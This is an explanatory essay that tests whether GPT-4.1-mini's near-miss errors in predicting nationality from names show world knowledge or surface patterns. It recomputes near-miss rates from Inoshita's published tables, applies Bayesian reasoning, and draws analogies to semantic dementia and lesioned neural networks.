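# Do language-model classifiers use world knowledge or surface patterns? What near-miss errors can show

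## The question and the study that raised it

Name-based nationality prediction means guessing a person's nationality from their written name alone. Demographers use it when census records omit nationality, companies use it to sort their customers, and genealogists use it to look for the region a family came from. For years, researchers trained programs to do this on long lists of names with known nationalities. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can do it without such a list and has done it better in recent tests. It is harder to establish what the model bases its guesses on.

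GPT-4.1-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller language models, labelled the name Nataliya Moroz as Ukrainian, but the data give the nationality as Belarusian. It also labelled A. A. Khan, who is Indian, as Pakistani. *Who Does This Name Remind You of?* (Inoshita, 2026) lists both cases among a few representative errors. Both are near misses, errors in which the model gets the nationality wrong but the region right.

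The model may have relied on a surface pattern, meaning a regularity in the input string itself, such as "-ovich" at the end of a name. If endings like "-iya" and "-oz" are more common in Ukrainian names than in others, a model that has learned this will lean towards "Ukrainian" without any information about Ukraine. Or the model may have used world knowledge, meaning information about people, places and customs that it learned from its training text and that the string "Nataliya Moroz" does not contain. For instance, it might have learned that people called Moroz live in both Ukraine and Belarus, and that the two countries are neighbours with similar naming customs. In that case, the model identified the right region but chose the wrong country.

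An earlier study, *Nationality and Region Prediction from Names* (Inoshita, January 2026), compared GPT-4.1-mini with six conventional programs. It described the language model's errors as mostly near misses and concluded that the model outperformed the other programs because of its world knowledge.

### Classifiers, language models and how to score them

A classifier is a program that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) describe the task as mapping an input x to a class y in a set Y. Here x is a name, treated as a sequence of characters, and Y is a list of nationalities. People usually build classifiers with supervised learning. They collect correctly labeled inputs, and an algorithm adjusts the program until it reproduces those labels well, in the hope that it will also label new inputs well.

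When such a program classifies names, its only input is the spelling. A simple model cuts each name into short runs of characters, called character n-grams, so "Moroz" yields "Mor", "oro", "roz" and others. It learns from the training list how much each run counts for or against each nationality. Given a new name, it adds up these weights and picks the nationality with the highest total. More elaborate models process the characters in order. *Name Nationality Classification with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Lee, Kim, Ko and colleagues, 2017) used a network that works through a sequence step by step and carries a running summary forward. On Olympic records, the network was more accurate than earlier models that relied on hand-designed features.

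The developer of a language model instead trains it to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. (Jurafsky and Martin point out that this is itself a kind of classification, with every possible next word as a class.) The trained model continues whatever text a user supplies, called the prompt, so a user can turn it into a classifier by writing out the instruction. A zero-shot prompt contains the instruction and the name but no solved examples, and a few-shot prompt adds some.

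The simplest score for a classifier is accuracy, the share of its predictions that are correct. Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, so labelling a Korean person "Japanese" lowers it as much as labelling them "Brazilian". A confusion matrix counts each kind of mistake separately. In the layout used in Cornell College's *CSC356 Machine Learning* (2021), each row stands for a true class and each column for a predicted one. The cell in the row "Belarusian" and the column "Ukrainian" counts the Belarusians whom the classifier labelled Ukrainian, and the cells on the diagonal count the correct predictions.

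A confusion matrix for 99 nationalities has 9,801 cells, which is too many to take in. If we group the nationalities by region, each prediction has one of three outcomes. Let y be the true nationality, ŷ the predicted one, and r(y) the region of y. A prediction is correct if ŷ = y, a near miss if ŷ ≠ y but r(ŷ) = r(y), and a far miss if r(ŷ) ≠ r(y).

Researchers draw the line between knowledge and surface patterns in different places. Dasanaike (2026), in *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, calls inferring ethnicity from names a "world knowledge" task because it requires information about what names mean and which groups carry them. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026), which tests how far models carry facts over from English to Persian, uses a stricter standard. It treats linking a subject from a cultural region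 with objects from the same region as a surface-level cue, not precise knowledge. When random wrong options were replaced with ones culturally close to the right answer, one model's accuracy in English fell from 67.4% to 51.6%. By that standard, a model that can place the name Moroz only somewhere in Eastern Europe has a shallow association. Inoshita contrasts character patterns with everything else, so the same association counts as knowledge if the model took it from its training text.

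### How Inoshita ran the comparison

The names come from name2nat, a collection of names in Roman letters that Park took, along with their nationality labels, from English Wikipedia. The training portion has 890,248 names, which Inoshita gives as the size of the whole collection. Nationalities are very unevenly represented in it, with 241,772 Americans and 8 Vincentians. Inoshita kept only nationalities with at least 500 names, which reduced the list from 173 to 99, and capped each at 800 by randomly discarding the excess. That left 75,345 names, with 60,277 for training, 7,534 for validation (checks during training) and 7,534 for the final test. The average name has 14.8 characters.

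The labels do not all correspond to states. English and Welsh stand beside British, and Tamil stands beside Indian.

Inoshita then sorted the 99 nationalities into 14 regions by location, culture and language. Eastern Europe and Africa have 15 nationalities each, Western Europe has 11, Oceania has two and Northern Europe has one. The regions form six continental groups: Asia, Europe, the Americas, the Middle East, Africa and Oceania.

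Inoshita tested six trained models and calls them all neural, but the first is a support vector machine (SVM), which is not a neural network. It weighs character runs of one to four letters, much as in the "Moroz" example above. FastText is a shallow network that uses runs of two to five letters. A convolutional network (CNN) scans for patterns of several lengths, and a BiLSTM processes the name in both directions. These four learn only from the list of names. Developers had already trained CANINE and XLM-RoBERTa on large bodies of text before Inoshita trained them further on names. CANINE processes single characters, while XLM-RoBERTa, whose earlier training covered more than 100 languages, processes fragments of words.

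The only language model in the comparison was GPT-4.1-mini, with no additional training. The zero-shot prompt included the list of 99 nationalities, and every prompt asked for the five most likely answers in order. Inoshita left the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters the output, at 1.0. Fewer than 0.2% of answers fell outside the list or could not be parsed.

The other five prompts varied how the model arrived at its answer. The few-shot prompt added 14 solved examples, one from each region. Chain-of-thought prompting had the model first write an analysis of the name's features, such as suffixes and sound patterns. Self-consistency took a majority vote over five independent answers. Least-to-most prompting went down the hierarchy from continent to region to nationality. Self-reflection had the model criticise its first answer and revise it if necessary.

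Inoshita ran every method three times and reported the mean accuracy. Inoshita tested regions and continents as separate tasks, in which each method predicted the broader category directly.

| Method | 99 nationalities | 14 regions | 6 continents |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 0.481 | 0.682 | 0.767 |
| fastText | 0.253 | 0.459 | 0.573 |
| CNN | 0.425 | 0.637 | 0.740 |
| BiLSTM | 0.402 | 0.647 | 0.744 |
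| CANINE | 0.450 | 0.683 | 0.776 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 0.446 | 0.690 | 0.780 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, zero-shot | 0.759 | 0.715 | 0.826 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, few-shot | 0.730 | 0.697 | 0.854 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, chain-of-thought | 0.709 | 0.697 | 0.827 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, self-consistency | 0.763 | 0.710 | 0.824 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, least-to-most | 0.619 | 0.661 | 0.832 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, self-reflection | 0.776 | 0.751 | 0.847 |

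The zero-shot prompt identified the correct nationality for 75.9% of the names, compared with 48.1% for the best trained model, which was also the simplest in design apart from fastText. Even the weakest prompt beat every trained model by a wide margin. Solved examples and written-out analysis both lowered the language model's score. Inoshita suggests that the examples biased the model towards particular patterns, and that the analysis sometimes committed it to a wrong hypothesis early.

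In the table, the zero-shot prompt did worse on 14 regions than on 99 nationalities, although the region task looks easier. Inoshita attributes this to a ceiling effect, in which the model already did so well on nationalities that it had little room to improve.

### The published table of errors

To analyze errors, Inoshita compared two of the twelve methods, the zero-shot prompt and XLM-RoBERTa, and sorted each method's 7,534 test predictions by region.

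| Outcome | GPT-4.1-mini, zero-shot | XLM-RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Correct nationality | 5,703 (0.757) | 3,292 (0.437) |
| Near miss | 788 (0.105) | 1,743 (0.231) |
| Far miss | 1,043 (0.138) | 2,499 (0.332) |
| Region accuracy | 0.862 | 0.668 |

Region accuracy is the share of all predictions that fall in the right region, including those that get the nationality right, but Inoshita describes the 0.862 as a share of the wrong answers. Seboe separately tested ChatGPT-4o on an international set of names and found a broadly similar pattern, with high accuracy for regions and moderate accuracy for countries.

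The language model's most frequent error was labelling English people British (67 times), followed by Tamils labelled Indian (60), Welsh people labelled British (46) and Uruguayans labelled Argentine (29). Some of its other common errors were less close, such as labelling 24 Cubans as Mexican, and 24 Jamaicans and 22 Australians as American. XLM-RoBERTa confused Belarusians with Russians and Moldovans with Romanians, but it also labelled 21 Brazilians as Portuguese and tended to assign Spanish-sounding names of many origins to Mexico.

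Inoshita reports that 66.7% of the language model's leading confusions stay within a region, against 60.0% for XLM-RoBERTa, though seven of the ten pairs printed for each model are within a region. The models differ more clearly in their confusion matrices, which cover 15 nationalities. The language model labels between 82% and 100% of each nationality correctly. Inoshita singles out its labelling of 16% of Belarusians as Ukrainian, the same mistake as with Nataliya Moroz. XLM-RoBERTa's accuracy drops to 53% for Chileans, 29% of whom it labels Basque and 12% Filipino.

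XLM-RoBERTa correctly classified a few names that the language model got wrong. Jordan Williams is Welsh, but the language model answered "American". According to Inoshita, both parts of the name are common across the English-speaking world, so the language model returned the most likely nationality, while XLM-RoBERTa had learned something specific from the training list. The language model also classified Francis Zé, a Cameroonian, as French. Inoshita thinks it recognised a French-language name but did not account for the French-speaking countries of Africa.

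### The argument for world knowledge

Inoshita first considers where the model's information could have come from. Under the zero-shot prompt, GPT-4.1-mini was given none of the 60,277 labelled names, yet it outscored every program trained on them. It must therefore have learned to connect names with nationalities earlier, from general text. That text contains much more than spellings, since names appear in biographies, news reports and histories alongside the countries and languages they belong to.

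The best prompt's lead over the best trained model is largest when the categories are finest. It is 0.295 with 99 nationalities, compared with 0.061 with 14 regions and 0.074 with six continents. Inoshita's explanation is that spelling alone is a good guide to coarse categories. "-ovic" points to a Slavic country and "-ez" to a Spanish-speaking one, and a program needs little more to find the continent. Spelling is much less help in telling a Belarusian from a Ukrainian, or an Argentine from a Uruguayan, because that takes finer information about how naming differs between two similar countries. In its strongest form, the argument is that a model with knowledge of the countries would pull ahead where spelling helps least, while there is no particular reason to expect this of a model that only matched letters more skilfully.

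Inoshita expects a program that has learned only which spellings go with which labels to make two kinds of error. It will favour labels that were frequent in training, and it will confuse nationalities whose names are spelled alike, even when the countries are an ocean apart. XLM-RoBERTa's preference for "Mexican" fits the first kind, and its confusion of Portuguese and Brazilian names fits the second. The language model typically confuses nationalities that are close in culture and history as well as geography. Inoshita reads this as a sign that the model first identifies which cultural sphere a name belongs to.

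Inoshita also looks at how accuracy changes with the number of training names per nationality. The SVM's accuracy is nearly the same for the most frequent third of nationalities (0.470) and the least frequent third (0.469). XLM-RoBERTa's falls from 0.481 to 0.372, and the zero-shot prompt's falls from 0.794 to 0.725. Inoshita's interpretation is that models with earlier training on general text inherit the imbalances of that text, which contains more English and European material. This is a weakness in practice, but it is consistent with the claim that the earlier training shapes the predictions.

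Inoshita states the conclusion more firmly in the abstract than in the discussion. In the discussion, language models "appear to" work from higher-level concepts, performing "inference beyond mere pattern matching". In the abstract, the findings indicate that the models' superiority stems from world knowledge. The follow-up paper takes this conclusion as a premise and assumes that the model has usable knowledge about real people. Its method has the model list famous namesakes and vote on their nationalities.

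### The limits Inoshita admits

All the names in the test are in Roman letters. Chinese, Arabic or Cyrillic script would itself give strong clues, and Inoshita expects that the scores and the kinds of error might change with the script. Romanisation also adds some noise, because one name can have several spellings.

Each person in the data also has only one correct label, although a name like "Lee" is common in Korea, China, Vietnam and the English-speaking countries. Migration, naturalisation and international marriage further weaken the link between name and nationality. Inoshita proposes that future tests accept several correct answers or score a probability distribution instead of a single choice.

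The third limit is that the study used only one language model, GPT-4.1 mini, and Inoshita leaves open whether the findings hold for others. The choice of model can matter a lot on related tasks. Dasanaike had 35 language models infer race from the names and locations of voters in Florida, and accuracy ranged from 43.5% to 81.2%, with GPT-4.1 mini at 75.3%. Repeating Inoshita's experiment on the original model will soon be difficult. OpenAI (2026) set 13 February 2026 as the date to withdraw it from ChatGPT, and the company now lists 14 January 2027 as the date when the April 2025 version stops accepting requests from developers.

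## Write down what each explanation predicts

The near misses that Inoshita found are evidence of world knowledge only if they would be less likely under a different explanation. If a program that only matched letters would make just as many near misses, they don't favour either explanation.

Bayes' rule puts a number on this. Let K be the hypothesis that the model uses world knowledge, S the hypothesis that it uses only surface patterns, and E the error we observe. Then

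P(K | E) / P(S | E) = [P(K) / P(S)] × [P(E | K) / P(E | S)]

The posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. The prior odds are how much more plausible K was than S before we saw the error, and the posterior odds are how much more plausible it is afterwards. The error affects the posterior odds only through the likelihood ratio, which is the error's probability under K divided by its probability under S.

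Suppose, using invented numbers, that K and S start out equally plausible, and that 60% of errors would be near misses under K and 50% under S. A single near miss then has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, which raises the probability of K from 50% to about 55%. Another test is to respell a name so that its typical ending disappears but a person could still recognise it, then check whether the model keeps its answer. If it would do so 60% of the time under K and 10% of the time under S, a kept answer has a likelihood ratio of 6 and raises the probability of K from 50% to about 86%. It would take about ten near misses in a row to raise it that far.

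Thousands of errors can make up for a weak ratio if they are independent, because their ratios then multiply. But errors are often not independent. When GPT-4.1-mini labels 67 English people British, a single tendency probably accounts for all 67. The result also depends heavily on the two assumed probabilities. If near misses would make up 60% of errors under S as well, the ratio is 1, and a thousand near misses leave the odds unchanged. So we need to estimate the share of near misses expected under S before we look at the errors, because almost any explanation can be adjusted afterwards to fit them.

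### Five ways to arrive at a near miss

"World knowledge" and "surface patterns" are too broad to predict such figures. At least five narrower explanations could account for near misses. They make different predictions about rare names, invented names and changed spellings, about the direction of errors, and about what happens when we ask for the region instead of the nationality.

In person recall, the model retrieves what it learned about the person who bears the name, or about a namesake, and gives that person's nationality. The names in Inoshita's test come from Wikipedia, so the model's training text may well mention many of these people. A near miss occurs when the model retrieves a namesake from a neighbouring country. Under this explanation, accuracy depends on how much people have written about the bearer, not on how common the name is. The model would easily classify a famous footballer's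 unusual name, but it could not use recall on an invented name.

The model may instead have general knowledge of naming customs. It might have learned that many Sikh men are called Singh, or that Spanish speakers often use two surnames, without any information about the person named. It should handle rare and even invented names if they follow a custom it has learned, and it should treat different romanisations of a name, such as Tchaikovsky and Chaikovskii, alike. Its errors should follow language, religion and migration, which often cross regional borders. Santokh Singh Matharu is Kenyan, but GPT-4.1-mini answered "Indian". Knowledge of Sikh names makes that a sensible guess, even though it is a far miss.

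A model that relies on character patterns should also classify rare and invented names correctly, provided that their letters are typical. It should treat a made-up name like "Trelkovich" much as it treats a real one with the same ending. It should fail when the informative letters are removed, even if a person would still recognise the name. When it makes errors, it should choose countries where names have similar spellings, however distant those countries are, as when XLM-RoBERTa labelled Chileans Basque or Filipino. But neighbouring countries often share a language and therefore spellings, so this explanation also predicts many near misses.

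Preference for common answers means that when the clues are weak, the model gives whichever answer was more common in its training text. These errors should run mostly one way, from the smaller group to the larger. All ten of GPT-4.1-mini's most frequent confusions run this way, including 22 Taiwanese people labelled Chinese and 22 Paraguayans labelled Argentine. XLM-RoBERTa's list is more mixed and includes 20 Austrians labelled German and 20 Germans labelled Austrian. A preference alone would produce the same answer for every name, so something else must first narrow the choice to a few countries. The error then counts as a near miss only if the largest of those countries is in the same region as the correct one. Under Inoshita's regions, labelling a Uruguayan as Argentine is a near miss, but labelling a Cuban as Mexican is not.

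Some labels can't be determined from a name alone. An English person is also British, and no knowledge of names will reveal which label Wikipedia's editors chose. Even an ideal guesser, which knows exactly how often each name occurs in each country and nothing else, would make such errors, so models of every design should tend to fail on the same names. Sometimes the error depends on the spelling. The Belarusian form of Nataliya Moroz is Natallia Maroz, and a model that gets the first form wrong might get the second right.

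| Explanation | Rare names | Invented names | Changed spelling | Direction of errors | Asking for the region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person recall | Good if people have written much about the bearer | Nothing to recall | Little effect while the person is recognisable | Towards a better-known namesake | Matches the remembered nationality |
| Naming customs | Good if the name follows a known custom | As good as for real names | Little effect if the name is still recognisable | Towards countries that share a language, religion or history | Easier than nationality |
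| Character patterns | Good if the letters are typical | As good as for real names with similar letters | Answer changes with the telling letters | Towards countries with similar spellings, near or far | Easier than nationality |
| Common answers | Falls back on large countries | Falls back on large countries | More answers for large countries as clues weaken | From smaller groups to larger ones | Drawn to common regions, perhaps against the nationality answer |
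| Indistinguishable names or labels | Hard only if several countries share the name | No correct answer exists | Helps if it restores a lost difference | Towards the country where the name is more common | Error disappears if both countries share a region |

Inoshita most needs to separate naming customs from character patterns, but these two explanations make nearly the same predictions about rare names, invented names and regions. Their predictions differ on changed spelling and, less sharply, on the direction of errors. Invented names are more useful for detecting whether the model recalls specific people. The last column also raises a problem for Inoshita's account, in which the model first identifies the cultural sphere. If it did, regions should be easier to classify than nationalities, but the zero-shot prompt scored lower on regions.

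### Why the explanations can hold together

The odds formula compares hypotheses that exclude each other, but more than one of these five explanations can apply to the same error. For example, GPT-4.1-mini labelled A. A. Khan, an Indian, as Pakistani. The letters of "Khan", or world knowledge about the name, may have narrowed the choice to South Asia. India and Pakistan both have many Khans, so the name could not determine the country, and a preference for one label may then have produced the label "Pakistani". It makes little sense to ask which of these was the real cause.

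We can still use the formula if we choose different hypotheses. The first is that character patterns, common answers and shared names together are enough to produce the model's errors. The second is that the model also uses knowledge of people or customs. Near misses then favour the second hypothesis only if they are more frequent than the first predicts.

The line between a pattern and a piece of knowledge is also unclear. In the introduction to the January paper, Inoshita says a language model might use the world knowledge that "-ovich" is a Slavic suffix found in Russia, Ukraine, Serbia and other countries. The paper also gives "-ovic" as an example of a character pattern. Both descriptions are right. The letters are a surface pattern because they are in the input string. Their link to Slavic countries is not in the string, so the model must have learned it, and in that sense it is knowledge.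 But the SVM also learns such a link when it learns from labelled names that "-ovich" counts in favour of "Serbian".

The explanations differ only in what else they predict the model can do with the link. Someone who knows that Russians form a patronymic from the father's name can work out that Ivan's son is Ivanovich and his daughter Ivanovna. The SVM would carry over whatever weight it gives to the shared letters "ov", but would need separate examples to learn the rest of "-ovna". A test for knowledge therefore has to go beyond the letter sequences that a model could have learned directly from labelled names.

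### Related-word errors in patients

Psychologists have long studied a similar near miss, in which a person looks at one object and names a related one. This error is common in semantic dementia, a brain disease that gradually destroys knowledge of what words and objects mean but leaves grammar, vision and day-to-day memory largely intact. A patient may call a pig, a goat and a sheep all "dog".

In *Structure and Deterioration of Semantic Memory* (2004), Rogers, Lambon Ralph and colleagues analysed how 15 such patients named 48 line drawings of animals and artefacts. They tested most of the patients several times over some years, for a total of 57 sessions. The patients rarely gave an animal's name to an artefact or the reverse. As the disease progressed, they more often gave no name at all, or a correct but overly general one, such as "animal". Errors like "dog" for a pig first became more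 frequent, then less frequent as the most impaired patients lost the ability to produce even a related name.

The researchers took these errors as a sign that knowledge of meaning has a structure and that specific details disappear before general ones. *Disorders of representation and control in semantic cognition* gives the example of patients who may still know that a camel has a mouth after largely forgetting its hump. The same paper notes that patients do better with familiar things than unfamiliar ones. This resembles the preference for common answers, since "dog" replaces "pig" much as "Argentine" replaces "Uruguayan".

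The number of related-word errors also rises and then falls as patients become more impaired. Similarly, we should be careful when comparing the near misses of a classifier that gets 76% of names right and one that gets 44% right.

Stroke patients with aphasia, a disorder of language, can also give the name of a related object instead, but researchers have usually explained their errors differently. According to *Naming and Knowing Revisited*, the standard view of the classical forms of aphasia is that the knowledge is intact but patients have trouble reaching it. These patients may misname a dog on one trial and name it correctly on another. The researchers could not see this inconsistency from a single wrong name, so they had to repeat the question.

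Noonan, Garrard and colleagues (2013) used a different task, which tests knowledge without requiring patients to name anything. In *Demonstrating the Qualitative Differences between Semantic Aphasia and Semantic Dementia*, they showed patients pictures of real objects beside altered, unreal ones. They attribute the stroke patients' difficulties to poor control over the use of knowledge rather than loss of that knowledge. *Semantic Dementia Shows both Storage and Access Disorders of Semantic Memory* reports that the two problems can also occur together.

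### The same errors in damaged networks

Rogers and colleagues also built a small neural network to find out how such errors arise. One set of units represented an object's appearance, another represented its name and description, and a middle layer connected them. They trained the network to produce any of these from the others, then deleted connections at random, repeating each level of damage 100 times. When they deleted between 10% and 35% of the connections, the network's errors changed in much the same way as the patients' did.

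In this network, a zebra and a horse produce similar activity in the middle layer because they share most of their features. When damage weakens the features that set the zebra apart, such as its stripes, the network can settle on "horse". No unit in the middle layer stands for a particular fact about zebras. Rogers and colleagues argue that human knowledge of meaning may also work through learned associations between what things look like and what people say about them, without a separate store of facts.

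An earlier network produced related-word errors from even less information. In *Lesioning an 'attractor' network*, Hinton and Shallice (1991) used it to model deep dyslexia, a disorder in which brain damage can lead someone to read "river" as "ocean". *Deep Dyslexia* (Plaut and Shallice, 1993) describes the design in detail. The network received the letters of 40 short words, eight from each of five categories such as animals and foods, and had to produce a meaning for each word. A meaning was a pattern of 68 features the researchers chose by hand, including "has legs" and "found on farms". Words in the same category tended to share features.

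Once the network had learned all 40 words, Hinton and Shallice removed units or connections, or added random noise. They counted an error when the output clearly matched the meaning of a wrong word. Damage at almost every location led to more errors like "dog" for "cat" than chance would produce.

When the network's output matched no word well enough to count as an answer, it was often still close to the right category. In one test, the researchers cut all the connections from the meaning units to a group of units that helped correct imperfect meanings. The network then got 40% of words right. When it gave no answer, its output was closest to the correct category 91.7% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. After one form of damage nearer the input, the figure was 48.3%.

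This network's only information about cats was a short list of features, and its designers had built the similarity between cats and dogs into that list. A system can therefore make near misses just because it has learned to treat some things as similar. Near misses are also a poor guide to where a fault lies, because damage in very different places produced the same mixture of errors. Shallice argued in 1988 that error patterns were not a suitable basis for generalising from patients to normal function.

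However, Hinton and Shallice used words whose spelling did not predict their category, an advantage that Inoshita lacks. Among all pairs of their 40 words, 36% shared a letter and 18% shared a category. If spelling and meaning were unrelated, about 6.5% of pairs should share both, and Plaut and Shallice found 6.2%. An excess of errors like "dog" for "cat" therefore had to come from the meanings that the network had learned. With names, spelling is related to region, as with "Moroz" and Eastern Europe. A near miss could therefore come from either spelling or world knowledge, and its likelihood ratio may be close to 1.

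An undamaged system can also make these errors. *Attractor dynamics in word recognition* reports that when words are hard to make out, people without dyslexia confuse words that are similar in meaning, as well as words that are similar in spelling. A network of the same type makes both kinds of error when only its input is degraded. A name shortened to initials and a surname, like A. A. Khan, is also a degraded input, so a model with excellent knowledge could still get it wrong.

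### Matching the number of errors and matching the items

Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026) applied the same method to a much larger model in *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*. They used LLaVA 1.6, a language model that also accepts images, and added random noise to one of its 40 layers at a time, varying the strength of the noise and the share of units affected. They ran each of the resulting 4,000 settings with 50 different random selections of units, then compared the model's answers on a standard picture-naming test with those of 278 people with aphasia.

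The comparison sorted answers into seven categories, including correct answers, related words, nonsense words and silence. A category matched if the model's count differed from the patient's by no more than a patient's score normally varies between two tests. For 97.8% of patients, the researchers found a version of the damaged model that matched at least six categories, but this is the best result of a very large search. When they took the median over the 50 random selections instead, the figure fell to 55.8%. Five settings drawn at random were enough to match 34.9% of patients.

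Very different damage could also reproduce the same patient's errors. The researchers matched one patient's errors by disturbing 10% of the units in layer 10, and matched them again by disturbing 30% of the units in layer 34 with stronger noise. They conclude that "a correspondence of outputs does not imply a correspondence of mechanisms".

The more informative result was the clearest mismatch, which involved real words that sound like the right one but have an unrelated meaning, such as "mat" for "cat". These errors made up about 38% of answers from patients who mainly made this type of error, but only about 8% of the model's answers, even at its most susceptible layer. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to the model not indexing words by sound.

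Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) turned this into a prediction in a follow-up study, *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*. They asked whether the model and the patients made each type of error on the same pictures. They point out that a model can match the proportions of a patient's errors exactly and still make those errors on different pictures. Before examining the data from 88 patients, they predicted that four types of answer would occur on the same pictures and that two types that depend on sound would not. They made no prediction about two other types.

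The results agreed with the predictions. Across 175 pictures, the correlation was 0.50 for correct answers and 0.32 for related-word errors, while for the two sound-based types it was 0.11 and 0.08, too small to distinguish from zero. Both of the open types also showed a correlation. The test was not entirely blind, because the group already knew that the model rarely made sound-alike errors, and a correlation of 0.32 leaves most of the variation unexplained. Still, the item-by-item comparison could have contradicted the explanation even if the totals matched.

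We could make the same comparison with names by checking whether GPT-4.1-mini gets the same people wrong as a pattern-only model, which can use only the characters of the name and the labels in its training list. Two models could have the same near-miss rate and still get different people wrong.

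## Calculate the near-miss rate and compare it

We need both models' answers to every name to find out whether they misclassify the same people. But the totals Inoshita published are enough to calculate what share of a model's errors are near misses and compare it with the share for a program that uses only the spelling.

### The language model and XLM-RoBERTa

In the January paper, Inoshita writes that the language model predicted the right region in 86.2% of cases even when it got the nationality wrong. That would make about 1,578 of its 1,831 errors near misses, but the paper's table lists 788. The 86.2% is the model's region accuracy, which also counts the 5,703 people whose nationality it got right.

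The near-miss rate leaves them out:

near-miss rate = near misses / (near misses + far misses)

The near-miss rate is 788/1,831 (43.0%) for the language model and 1,743/4,242 (41.1%) for XLM-RoBERTa. So when the language model gets the nationality wrong, it usually gets the region wrong too, and XLM-RoBERTa's errors fall in the right region almost as often.

The region accuracies of the two models are much further apart, at 86.2% and 66.8%. To see why, let A be a model's accuracy on nationalities and N its near-miss rate. Then

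region accuracy = A + (1 − A) × N

The language model's region accuracy is 0.757 + 0.243 × 0.430 = 0.862, and XLM-RoBERTa's is 0.437 + 0.563 × 0.411 = 0.668. If XLM-RoBERTa had the language model's near-miss rate, its region accuracy would rise by only about one point, to 0.679. The other 18 points of the 19-point gap come from the language model getting more nationalities right.

The remaining difference of 1.9 points between the near-miss rates could be an accident of which names ended up in the test. A two-sample test compares the difference with its standard error, which is roughly how much such differences vary by chance. Together, the models made 6,073 errors, of which 2,531 (41.7%) were near misses. So

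standard error = √[0.417 × 0.583 × (1/1,831 + 1/4,242)] ≈ 0.0138

z = 0.0195 / 0.0138 ≈ 1.4

Researchers usually want a z of about 2 before they treat a difference as real. If both models had the same underlying rate, a difference at least this large would turn up about 16% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.8 points in XLM-RoBERTa's favour to 4.7 points in the language model's favour.

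This test assumes that the errors are independent, which they are not. Seven pairs of nationalities account for 271 of the language model's 788 near misses. XLM-RoBERTa's near misses are more spread out, and the seven same-region pairs among its ten most frequent confusions account for 147 of 1,743. The errors are clustered, so the formula understates the uncertainty. If they effectively came in identical pairs, z would fall to 1.0. Both models also classified the same people, so their errors are not two separate samples. The z of 1.4 is only a rough guide, but it gives no reason to think that the language model's errors are much closer to the truth than XLM-RoBERTa's.

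### What random errors would look like

Suppose a program picks its wrong answers at random from the 98 incorrect nationalities. Eastern Europe has 15 nationalities, so for a person from there, 14 of the 98 wrong answers (14.3%) are near misses. Oceania has only two, so one of the 98 is a near miss. Northern Europe has only one, so an error on a name from there can never be a near miss.

To get an average, we can count every combination of a true nationality and a wrong answer. There are 99 × 98 = 9,702 of them. A region with n nationalities contains n × (n − 1) combinations that count as near misses, and across the 14 regions these add up to

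2(15×14) + 11×10 + 2(10×9) + 2(7×6) + 6×5 + 2(5×4) + 3×2 + 2(2×1) = 874

The chance level is therefore 874/9,702, or 9.0%. This treats all nationalities as equally common, but weighting the regions by their number of training names also gives 9.0%.

Both models' errors fall in the right region four to five times as often as random errors would. This shows that the models get some information from the name, but random guessing is a very weak baseline because it ignores the name. We need to know how often a program that uses only the letters makes near misses.

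### Seven systems with similar rates

XLM-RoBERTa and CANINE can't be used to answer that question, because both may have picked up some world knowledge from pretraining on general text. The SVM uses only surface patterns, and its training data did not include information about which nationalities belong to the same region.

In the follow-up paper, Inoshita breaks down the errors of the SVM and six other systems on a test set built in the same way. The six include the paper's own recall method, which votes using the nationalities of famous namesakes. Inoshita reports near misses and far misses as shares of all predictions. The last column below shows near misses as a share of errors.

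| System | Correct | Near misses | Far misses | Near-miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 47.6% | 19.8% | 32.6% | 37.8% |
| CANINE | 43.4% | 23.7% | 32.9% | 41.9% |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 43.7% | 23.1% | 33.2% | 41.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, chain-of-thought | 69.9% | 13.0% | 17.1% | 43.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, self-consistency | 75.8% | 10.3% | 13.9% | 42.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, self-reflection | 77.1% | 9.8% | 13.0% | 43.0% |
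| GPT-4.1-mini, recall method | 81.4% | 7.6% | 10.9% | 41.1% |

Accuracy ranges from 43% to 81%, but the near-miss rate stays between 37.8% and 43.2%. The SVM uses only character patterns and has the lowest rate, but that rate is still about four times the chance level.

We can also use the SVM to make a first estimate for the odds formula. Suppose near misses make up 37.8% of errors if a model uses only surface patterns, and 43.0% if it also uses world knowledge. A near miss then has a likelihood ratio of 0.430/0.378 = 1.14, which raises the probability of world knowledge from 50% to 53%. A far miss has a ratio of 0.570/0.622 = 0.92, which lowers the probability from 50% to 48%. The language model made more far misses than near misses, so most of this evidence cancels out.

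Even such small ratios could add up to strong evidence over 1,831 errors. The near-miss rates of the SVM and the zero-shot prompt differ by about five points, which gives a z of 3.8 if the errors are independent. The difference may well be real, but overlapping labels such as English and British could account for much of it. A more serious problem is that the 37.8% rate comes from a pattern-only model that gets fewer than half of the names right. A pattern-only model as accurate as GPT-4.1-mini might have a rate of 35% or 45%, and at 45% the near misses would be evidence against world knowledge.

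### Two papers, opposite conclusions

In the January paper, Inoshita treats near misses as a sign of the language model's knowledge. In the follow-up, near misses make up 19.8% to 23.7% of the trained models' predictions, compared with 7.6% to 13.0% for the methods that use the language model. This time, Inoshita takes the higher figures to mean that the trained models cannot distinguish similar nationalities.

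Both arguments for the language model rely on a figure that depends heavily on accuracy. When a model gets more nationalities right, its region accuracy tends to rise. Its near misses also tend to become a smaller share of all predictions, because it makes fewer errors of every kind. The more accurate model can therefore score better on both figures even if its errors are no different in kind. When we divide near misses by the number of errors instead, most of the difference disappears.

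In the follow-up paper, 46.7% of the recall method's most frequent confusions stay within a region, compared with 66.7% for the self-reflection prompt. (These figures correspond to 7 and 10 out of 15 pairs, although the paper prints only ten pairs for each.) By the January paper's reasoning, the recall method would seem to use less world knowledge than self-reflection, even though its design depends on knowledge of real people. Inoshita argues that the recall method has removed many of the easy within-region errors, so difficult cross-region errors make up more of the remainder.

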